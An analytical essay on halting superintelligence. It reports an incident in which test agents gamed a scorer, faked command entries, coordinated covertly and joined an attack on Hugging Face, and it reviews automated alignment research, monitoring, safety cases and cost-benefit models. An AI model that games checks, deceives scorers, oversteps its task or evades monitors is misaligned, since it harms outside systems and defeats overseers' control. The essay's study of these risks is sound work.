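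Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags immediately.

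Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted the word "GO". A few refused to take part. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

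OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided to let the test continue. OpenAI did not begin to shut the test down until 19 July.

OpenAI blames the attack largely on reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. It found that during an earlier training run, agents had increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and scoring code. The training rewarded this behaviour, which may have made the agents more likely to repeat it in the test.

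The attack is good evidence that developers do not reliably control what their systems pursue. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone, and its training may have encouraged the attack. The attack is weaker evidence for the kind of system MIRI describes, one with a lasting goal of its own, because these agents were trying to score well on a test or helping other agents do so.

Some of OpenAI's findings were reassuring. It had run the test without many of the safeguards in its products. When it later added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it made both checks after it knew what to look for, and a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when agents can recruit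 one another, since a single agent started the main message board.

METR could not determine how much worse the behaviour might get. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators also had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

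### Could AI systems do the alignment research?

Some alignment researchers hope to solve the problem by having each generation of AI systems help align the next. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, the older one may be good enough to help find and correct the newer one's faults. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that AI systems could do a huge amount of the experimental work, including research on how to detect systems that are secretly scheming.

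There is already some evidence that AI can do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. The agents did better than human researchers. Wen and colleagues say alignment research has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so automation could speed it up considerably.

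Anthropic reported a more ambitious experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and using the scores to improve their next attempt.

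Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with human researchers overstates the agents' advantage. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent, but the agents' figure is for the best of many attempts and the humans' is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human one, and the humans had at most eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour against $150.

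Another part of the experiment comes closer to the step-by-step plan. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap, nearly matching the 72 per cent that Anthropic's own work achieved in the released version. But the released model still fell well short of a perfect score, even on faults researchers already knew how to measure.

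Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public tests for them existed. Their agents could try an idea, see the score and try again. The agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of runs, for example by hiding their use of test data from the automated reviewer. The researchers excluded those runs, but the reviewer that caught them was another copy of Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns that such monitoring might not work on future models.

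The best reply to the step-by-step plan comes from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could convince people that a dangerous system was safe, even if the AIs doing the research were not secretly working against their makers. Someone eventually has to judge what all the test results mean for a system that nobody can safely try out, and people are bad at judgements of this kind. AI systems that learn from human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice.

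Another concern is that safety evidence may be added up as if it were independent when it isn't. Suppose five tests each have a one in five chance of passing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the system has about a one in 3,000 chance of passing all five. If they all share the same blind spot, the chance is still one in five. AIs doing research are especially likely to share blind spots if they had the same training, so a thousand studies by copies of one model may add much less certainty than a thousand independent studies would.

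Reviewers already have many errors to catch in the work of current models. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished its task in 29 per cent of samples. People can easily spot many of these errors today, but spotting them will get harder as the work becomes more complicated.

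Bowkis and colleagues suggest research on how to train AI systems for work that people can't easily check, but they do not conclude that development must stop. Human alignment researchers also make errors of judgement. A halt would not prevent these errors, though it would give researchers more time to find them. A halt might even suit the step-by-step plan, because a ban on more capable systems would not have to stop researchers from using existing ones to study alignment. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align a superintelligence, so it expects less from this work than Anthropic does.

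### Could people recover from a failure?

MIRI asks readers to imagine superintelligence as, at least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and never sleep. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. Experiments would slow them down, since thinking faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction, but MIRI expects them to find ways to need fewer experiments. A system like this would also have good reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

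If AI improves gradually, though, the first systems to misbehave seriously will be much weaker than that. A commenter on *The Problem* on LessWrong objected that the argument for an AI takeover becomes much more complicated if AI systems spend some time at roughly human level. People could learn from the failures of such systems and build better defences, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want.

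The July attack fits this more hopeful view in one respect, because people did regain control. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI shut down the test and strengthened its safeguards. The attack also fits MIRI's view. OpenAI had rebuilt its software store in early July and wiped the agents' messages, but agents set up a new message board within hours of the test restarting.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the next such incident could be harder to stop. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she calls this one "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them,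 while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI.

Cotra's percentage is only an impression, and nobody has observed the later steps. Her more useful point is that the July agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky", because they were trying to fool a scorer. People stopped those agents, but that is little evidence that they could stop agents that try to hide from people.

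People might never recover from a superintelligence that had the wrong goals and outperformed them at everything. This claim is much less convincing for a system only slightly better than the best human experts. Supporters of pacing can therefore argue for small steps, with time to check each one. Amodei has proposed that Congress bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones. MIRI objects that nobody can tell in advance which step people won't recover from, and recursive self-improvement would make the steps larger and harder to predict.

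### What can tests on weaker systems show?

MIRI compares testing an AI system to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to see whether they would abuse real power. A system may behave well in a test only because it has no way to take over.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will not put an AI system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in less important jobs, and that a system that badly misunderstands instructions will fail early. This is reasonable for ordinary products. It should catch incompetent systems, but it is less likely to catch a system that understands the instructions and behaves well only when watched. It also gives little protection inside AI companies. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and it did its damage during the test meant to measure how dangerous it was.

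AI companies' own risk ratings have a similar limitation. In a 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic rated the risk that misaligned behaviour by the model would contribute to a catastrophe as very low, though not negligible, partly because the model was not capable of complicated sabotage without being caught. That was a good reason not to be alarmed about Claude Opus 4, but it won't apply to a model that is capable of such sabotage. Evan Hubinger can therefore say, without contradicting himself, that the risk from Anthropic's present models is low and that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

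Evidence from current systems is still useful. The July attack shows that a leading company's methods failed in a way its staff did not foresee, but it does not show that the fault is unfixable. Anthropic's experiment shows that AI systems can correct known faults when people can reliably measure them. The result would be more reassuring if the same methods kept working on much larger models and on faults that nobody had told the agents about. Even then, researchers would be extrapolating from systems that could not overpower them to one that could.

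If MIRI is right that only a real superintelligence can provide the final test, no amount of research during a halt could make the first attempt completely safe, so a halt that waited for certainty would never end. Supporters of a halt need to accept other evidence, such as a much better understanding of how these systems work inside, and to say how much remaining risk they would tolerate.

### Why can't one careful company simply stop?

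In 2026 AI companies showed that they can stop for a while. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after a model evaded restrictions on its internet access. On 30 November Anthropic announced it would delay starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Business Standard reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable.

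OpenAI said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another, The Business Times reports. He also asked Congress to give the government the power to halt development temporarily. A chief executive has an interest in describing a short delay as a large sacrifice, but the gap between the leading companies really is small. If Anthropic stopped for a year, its competitors would probably overtake it and continue development.

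The premise therefore holds for long stops but not short ones. MIRI may want a halt lasting decades, which no company could manage alone while its rivals kept selling better models. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if every American company stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so they propose an agreement between governments that covers every country.

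## What would count as solved, and who would decide?

An agreement to halt superintelligence until alignment is solved needs a rule for what must be true before the halt ends. A rule that is too strict will make the halt permanent, while one that is too loose could let a government end it after a few encouraging tests and cause the disaster the halt's supporters wanted to prevent.

The best-known condition for lifting a halt is the Future of Life Institute's, which requires strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the development of superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Neither requirement specifies what an official should check, though both sound reasonable.

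### Whose consensus?

The Institute's wording leaves open which scientists have to agree. Researchers at AI companies know the most capable systems best, but their salaries and shares depend on building more of them. Many alignment researchers chose the field because they were already worried. Most other AI researchers have less at stake, but some have barely thought about superintelligence. Governments could appoint a panel to review the evidence, as they do for climate change, but they would disagree about who should sit on it.

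It is also unclear how many scientists must agree. Ninety per cent would be a broad consensus on most questions, but here it would leave one expert in ten thinking that the system was unsafe. A survey could also mislead, since AI Impacts got inconsistent answers when it varied the wording of its question about extinction.

Scientists who agree about the evidence may still disagree about what "safely" means. In the Institute's press release, Hardin quotes Bengio asking for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". Hardly anything useful meets that standard, since even a chemistry textbook can help someone poison people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses a lower standard, that a system is safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk. Someone must then decide which risks are acceptable, and scientists have no special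 authority to do that.

The word "will" makes the Institute's condition harder to meet. Scientists might agree that a careful developer could build superintelligence safely but doubt that the actual developers would be careful. Taken literally, the condition would then keep the ban in place even after someone had solved alignment.

Good evidence might not produce a consensus either, because people start from such different estimates of the danger. Suppose a test passes 90 per cent of safe designs but also 10 per cent of dangerous ones. A scientist who initially gives a design a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous should lower that to about 1 per cent when it passes. A scientist who starts at 90 per cent should lower it only to 50 per cent, and the design would have to pass two more tests, each independent of the others, to bring that down to about 1 per cent. The most worried scientists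 could therefore reasonably ask for three times as much evidence.

### What would show that the public agrees?

Opinion polls are a poor way to establish public buy-in. In September 2026, support for a halt differed by 20 points between two polls with different wording. A government that wanted to lift the ban, or a campaign group that wanted to keep it, could choose the wording that suited its case. Some of the 64 per cent who sided with the Institute in its own poll never want superhuman AI, so no scientific finding would persuade them.

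It also matters which public has to agree. An American majority could speak for Americans, but everyone else would face the same risk, and most people live in countries where no company is close to building superintelligence.

A vote in an elected legislature held after scientists had published their verdict would be harder to manipulate than a poll. The binding citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants would give their members more time to study the evidence. Either would still leave out most of the world unless many countries took part.

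OpenAI has adopted a similar pair of conditions for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. It says developers should not pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. This language commits its users to so little that both a company trying to build superintelligence and a group that wants to ban it can use it.

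### Could a regulator decide?

Legislators could leave the decision to an agency. In June 2026 Amodei proposed such an arrangement for frontier models, based on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft. As The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains, outside testers would check each model for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

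Unlike a loose scientific consensus, a regulator can demand documents, hire specialists and answer to an elected government. Giving the decision to a regulator settles who decides, but the regulator still needs to know what to look for. An aircraft inspector already knows a great deal about how aircraft fail. But Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI.

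An international inspectorate would have the same problem. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and also called making a superintelligence safe "an open research question".

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose tying the safeguards they want from AI companies to a series of capability thresholds. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Shared standards might be a useful start while companies are still building, but they would be a bad way to decide when to end a legal ban, because the companies making that decision would stand to profit from it.

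OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each word (or part of a word) that actually comes next in a text of N words, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure a system's goals, so a regulator could use it to decide when to demand evidence of safety, but not as evidence that the system is safe.

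### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can look for the weakest claim.

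The main claim in a safety case for a training run might be that the run will not cause a catastrophe. A developer could support this by showing that the model isn't capable enough to cause one, that it can't escape its restrictions, or that it wouldn't try. A developer couldn't use the first argument for a superintelligence, and few people would trust restrictions designed by humans to hold a system that outperforms them at everything. The case would therefore depend almost entirely on showing that the model wouldn't try, which is the alignment problem. A safety case would help reviewers identify exactly what they still needed to know, but it would not solve alignment.

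On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complicated in new ways at each level of capability.

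Some of OpenAI's guidelines are specific enough for an outsider to check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would track how often a model recognises it is being tested, and set a level at which work must stop. They would also hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to conceal what it was doing. They would keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody could alter.

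Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. That rule alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer would need separate arguments for using the finished model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had begun using safety cases. It also said it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's own safety advisers may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*,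 the company's leaders could reject the advisers' recommendations.

Giving each manager a veto is a safeguard, but all of them work for a company that falls behind its competitors whenever it waits. A legislature that used safety cases to decide when to end a halt would need reviewers who gained nothing from approving them. Reviewers could also make honest mistakes if a long, well-organised argument rested on tests that all missed the same fault, as Bowkis and colleagues warn about automated alignment research.

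Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that understanding of AI risk may need decades to mature. He suggests that companies adopt rough commitments now and revise them as they learn, much as they develop their products. This is sensible while people can recover from mistakes, but it is poor guidance for ending a ban on superintelligence, because people might not recover from the first serious mistake.

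### A numerical risk limit

A law could instead require developers to show that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated number. Legislators would then have to say how much risk they would accept. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, while a 1 per cent chance amounts to 80 million.

They would also have to say whether the limit applied to each training run or to all runs together. If a regulator accepted a 1 per cent risk for each run, and the risks were independent, the total risk after 20 runs would be about 18 per cent. A limit on the total would be safer, but countries and companies would have to divide it among themselves.

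Proving that a system is under the limit would be harder than choosing the limit. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that a risk is under one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. Nobody could run that many trials of a superintelligence if a single failure might be permanent.

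Nuclear engineers also have few serious accidents to learn from. They estimate how often each pump, valve and operator fails, then calculate the chance that several fail together. But they know what the parts are and how they interact, and the parts don't look for ways around the safety system, as a misaligned superintelligence might. Without a comparable method for AI, a developer's risk estimate would be an expert's guess, and experts' guesses about the chance of extinction differ enormously.

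Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can never reduce the risks "to precisely zero" but can make them "very small" with the right choices. Legislators could reasonably ask him how small he means and how he would know that the risks were that small.

### A theory that predicts behaviour

The strongest evidence that alignment had been solved would be a theory researchers could use to predict how a system would behave before anyone built it, as structural engineers calculate what a bridge will carry. Researchers could publish predictions about how a planned model would behave in situations unlike its training, including how it would misbehave, and somebody independent would check them once the model existed. If the predictions held for several generations of models, they would be far more convincing than a good test score, which a model can get by behaving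 well only while people are watching.

Current methods fall far short of this test. Developers can predict fairly well how perplexity will fall as they add computing power, but not what the resulting model will do. With a theory that met the test, OpenAI would have foreseen the Hugging Face attack.

A theory with an excellent record up to the human level could still be wrong beyond it, where accuracy matters most. It is also possible that nobody will ever find such a theory for systems this complicated.

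Every test has a different weakness, so it makes sense to require several. Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The proposal would also require strong controls on misuse and the spread of the technology, and a single project, monitored by the whole world, would build the superintelligence. The US and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, so in practice two governments might decide for everyone.

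### What if nobody can ever pass?

Critics can argue that a conditional prohibition would be permanent in practice. If the final test of alignment requires a real superintelligence, the law would forbid the test needed to lift the ban. A few respected scientists could then reasonably withhold their agreement and block a consensus indefinitely.

Supporters of a halt reply that developers should bear the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, however long that takes. Altman accepted much of this in September, when he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

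Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So when the evidence is unclear, Anthropic keeps building, while the Institute's prohibition would make everyone wait. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls even the standard of care that Anthropic wants competitors to copy "woefully inadequate". Waiting is the better default when the risk is extinction because, unlike a pause, extinction is permanent.

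But putting the burden of proof on developers does not mean they could ever meet it. A drug company can run trials on volunteers, and regulators approve medicines that harm some patients. If developers of superintelligence had to prove that it could never harm anyone, their research would be pointless.

Supporters of a conditional prohibition could partly solve this problem by ending the halt in stages. A monitored project might build a system slightly more capable than existing ones, compare its behaviour with published predictions, and get permission for another step only if the predictions were correct. This would produce some of the evidence that a complete halt prevents, but it would also bring back some of the danger, because nobody knows at which step a failure would be impossible to recover from.

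### What if the halt ends too soon?

Recent pauses give a reason to worry that a halt could instead end too soon. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had checked its safeguards and had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI both set that condition and judged when it had been met. The company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That may have been long enough to fix the fault in the network settings that had let a model reach the internet, but it was too short to learn much about alignment.

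Governments would be under pressure too. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to choose between keeping the halt while someone else secretly builds superintelligence and abandoning it to build their own. An intelligence report about a secret project, accurate or not, could end a halt without any progress on alignment.

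Legislators could make the halt less likely to end too early by publishing the tests before it begins, giving the decision to people who would not profit from ending the halt, and requiring more than one body to agree. Each of these measures would also make the halt harder to end once it was no longer needed. Publishing the tests would add the least difficulty, and it would help prevent the halt from ending too early or lasting too long, because officials could not quietly lower the standard or keep raising it.

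### Keeping the option or closing it

Supporters of a conditional ban disagree with supporters of a permanent one about whether anyone should build superintelligence even if it were safe. Bengio writes of advancing safely towards it because such systems could help solve major global problems. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the possible benefits of AI smarter than humans were too great for society to stop its development forever. A permanent ban would give up those benefits even if somebody solved alignment.

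Some people who signed the Institute's conditional statement sound as if they want a permanent ban. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. If so, nobody could ever satisfy the condition. Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", since controllable tools could provide AI's benefits. If narrower tools can cure the same diseases, a permanent ban would sacrifice much less than OpenAI suggests.

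A permanent ban would also give companies no test to manipulate, and it would keep an obedient superintelligence out of a dictator's hands. But someone who fears only misalignment has no reason to keep the ban after researchers solve alignment.

A later legislature can also repeal a "permanent" ban, so the practical difference is in the argument needed to lift it. Developers could argue for lifting a conditional ban by showing that they had passed its test, whereas with a permanent ban they would have to persuade legislators that the original decision was wrong. Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence permanently, says "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Someone who wanted the ban lifted as soon as people could control such a system could use the same slogan.

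## Would a halt cost more than it saves?

A halt would postpone the good that superintelligence might do as well as the harm. If superintelligence could cure diseases that nothing else can, some people would die waiting for those cures. Supporters of a halt therefore need to show that it would reduce the risk of extinction enough to justify those deaths.

### The case against waiting

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the Sanders-Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He says AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative, and he wants safety research to continue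 alongside development.

Castro compares the benefits of existing AI with the dangers of future AI. The benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers, because nobody has built it. But his objection is stronger against Sanders and Casar's bill than against a narrower ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could cover much less capable AI than most campaigners have in mind.

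Other critics argue that a halt would harm patients. *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It* (2026), a column in Townhall, warns that a slowdown could mean missed insights and delayed diagnoses. It notes that US regulators had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026, and that one of the newest recognises heart attacks that the usual criteria miss. A ban on superintelligence would not remove these devices from hospitals. The column's better example is antibiotic discovery, because researchers there already use general-purpose frontier models and might get further with more capable ones.

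Supporters of a slowdown reply that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, writes that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could go on using ChatGPT as before. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says current models could drive years of innovation and economic growth. If so, a halt would forgo only what superintelligence would add to existing AI and ordinary medicine, though that could still be a lot.

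In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the most ambitious case that a halt would do more harm than good. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will certainly do so before long. Superintelligence might also help people avoid wars and defend themselves against engineered diseases.

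Bostrom's comparison is a useful reminder that waiting is not safe either. But a heart patient can refuse surgery, whereas building superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once, including healthy children and people who had said no.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much a halt would have to achieve. Suppose N people are alive, d people die each year, and superintelligence could prevent a share s of those deaths. A halt that delays superintelligence by T years then costs s × d × T lives. If the halt lowers the chance of extinction by Δp, it saves Δp × N lives on average. It therefore saves more lives than it costs if

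Δp > s × d × T / N

With 8.2 billion people and 60 million deaths a year, the threshold for each year of delay is about 0.73 percentage points if s is 1, and about 0.073 if s is 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Delay | Reduction needed if superintelligence could prevent all deaths | Reduction needed if it could prevent a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.73 points | 0.07 points |
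| 5 years | 3.7 points | 0.37 points |
| 10 years | 7.3 points | 0.73 points |
| 50 years | 37 points | 3.7 points |

The size of the risk limits how long a halt is worthwhile. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, and superintelligence would prevent every death, even a halt that made superintelligence perfectly safe should last at most about 14 years. At a 1 per cent risk, the limit is about 16 months. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, both limits are ten times longer.

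The calculation slightly understates the case for a halt, because superintelligence would prevent deaths only if it didn't first kill everyone. T is the delay to superintelligence, which might be longer or shorter than the halt.

Counting years of life instead of lives can change the threshold. Most people who die in a given year are old, so a cure might give each of them only ten more years. If the average person would lose forty years to extinction, the threshold would fall to about 0.18 points a year. But if superintelligence ended ageing, preventing a death might add centuries of life. Extinction would then deprive everyone else of those centuries too, so the threshold would return to about 0.73 points.

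### How many deaths could superintelligence prevent?

Several people with medical or scientific training doubt that intelligence is what medicine lacks. In an Atlantic essay summarized by Goargula AI News (2026), Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that clinical trials, limited biological data and the ethics of experimenting on people hold back cancer research. She says she would rather wait longer for medical advances if that gave society time to prepare for AI's other effects.

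Emilia Javorsky, a physician, makes a similar argument in an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026). Her father died of cancer more than ten years ago, and when she reviewed the medical literature again, she found that the survival rate had hardly changed. She considers this urgent, but asks whether a race to superintelligence is the best use of the money. Patients and their families could reasonably take either side.

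A reader of *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that scientists designed the Covid vaccine very quickly, and that trials, manufacturing and distribution took most of the time. In the discussion of *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, on the same forum, another reader suggested that a superintelligence could learn from trillions of experiments on miniature laboratory devices instead of long human trials. That would help find promising treatments, but regulators would probably still want them tested on people.

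Slow clinical trials would reduce the number of deaths caused by a halt only if they kept some cures from ever reaching patients, or if ordinary medicine found the same cures in the meantime. Suppose cures would take ten years to reach patients after superintelligence arrived. A one-year halt would still make every cure arrive a year late, so it would cause as many deaths as if cures reached patients immediately, though the deaths would come ten years later.

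The share s is therefore the difference between what superintelligence would eventually achieve and what people would achieve without it. Nobody knows how large this difference is. A value near 1 requires nearly ending ageing, accidents and violence, which is possible but a strong assumption.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's best-known result is that building superintelligence immediately would give people a higher life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below about 97 per cent. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it therefore increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years to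 the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is an argument against a permanent ban, not against a temporary halt. Someone who waits ten years and survives can still have the 1,400 years. Bostrom therefore asks how long people should wait while researchers make superintelligence safer.

His answer depends on the risk at the start and on how much of the remaining risk safety research removes each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many combinations, including these:

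| Risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon falls. It is often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. At 10 per cent progress a year, the best time to go ahead in the model is when the risk of extinction has fallen to about 19 per cent. Most people would find that shocking, but it follows from putting so much value on the centuries of life that success would bring.

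The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 years left, but most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die next year. With 8.2 billion people, that rate means 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times what his own figure of 170,000 a day implies.

Putting the actual death rate of about 0.73 per cent into his equation, and changing nothing else, raises the best wait from eight months to nearly twelve years when the risk starts at 20 per cent and progress is 10 per cent a year. Twelve years is somewhat too long, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. But in cases like this one, much of the reason the model gives short waits is a simplification.

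Bostrom tests how other assumptions change the best wait with a 50 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress. It rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future. It falls to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good. It rises again, to 8.4 years, if he also assumes that most people would not bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left.

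Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from going ahead early, and Bostrom argues that a government that prioritises the worst off should wait less. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would accept a 19 per cent chance of killing their grandchildren. Bostrom acknowledges that concern for grandchildren could make an old person prefer to wait.

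### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now. One LessWrong commenter on his paper compared this to a sociopath's reasoning, and argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not defend this approach as the correct view overall, but thought it could be part of a better one. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations.

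Counting future generations matters even if people care less about them than about themselves. If ten times as many people were born later as are alive today, and each counted equally, the threshold would fall from 0.73 to about 0.07 points a year. A delay of a few years would postpone the benefits for future generations, while extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction.

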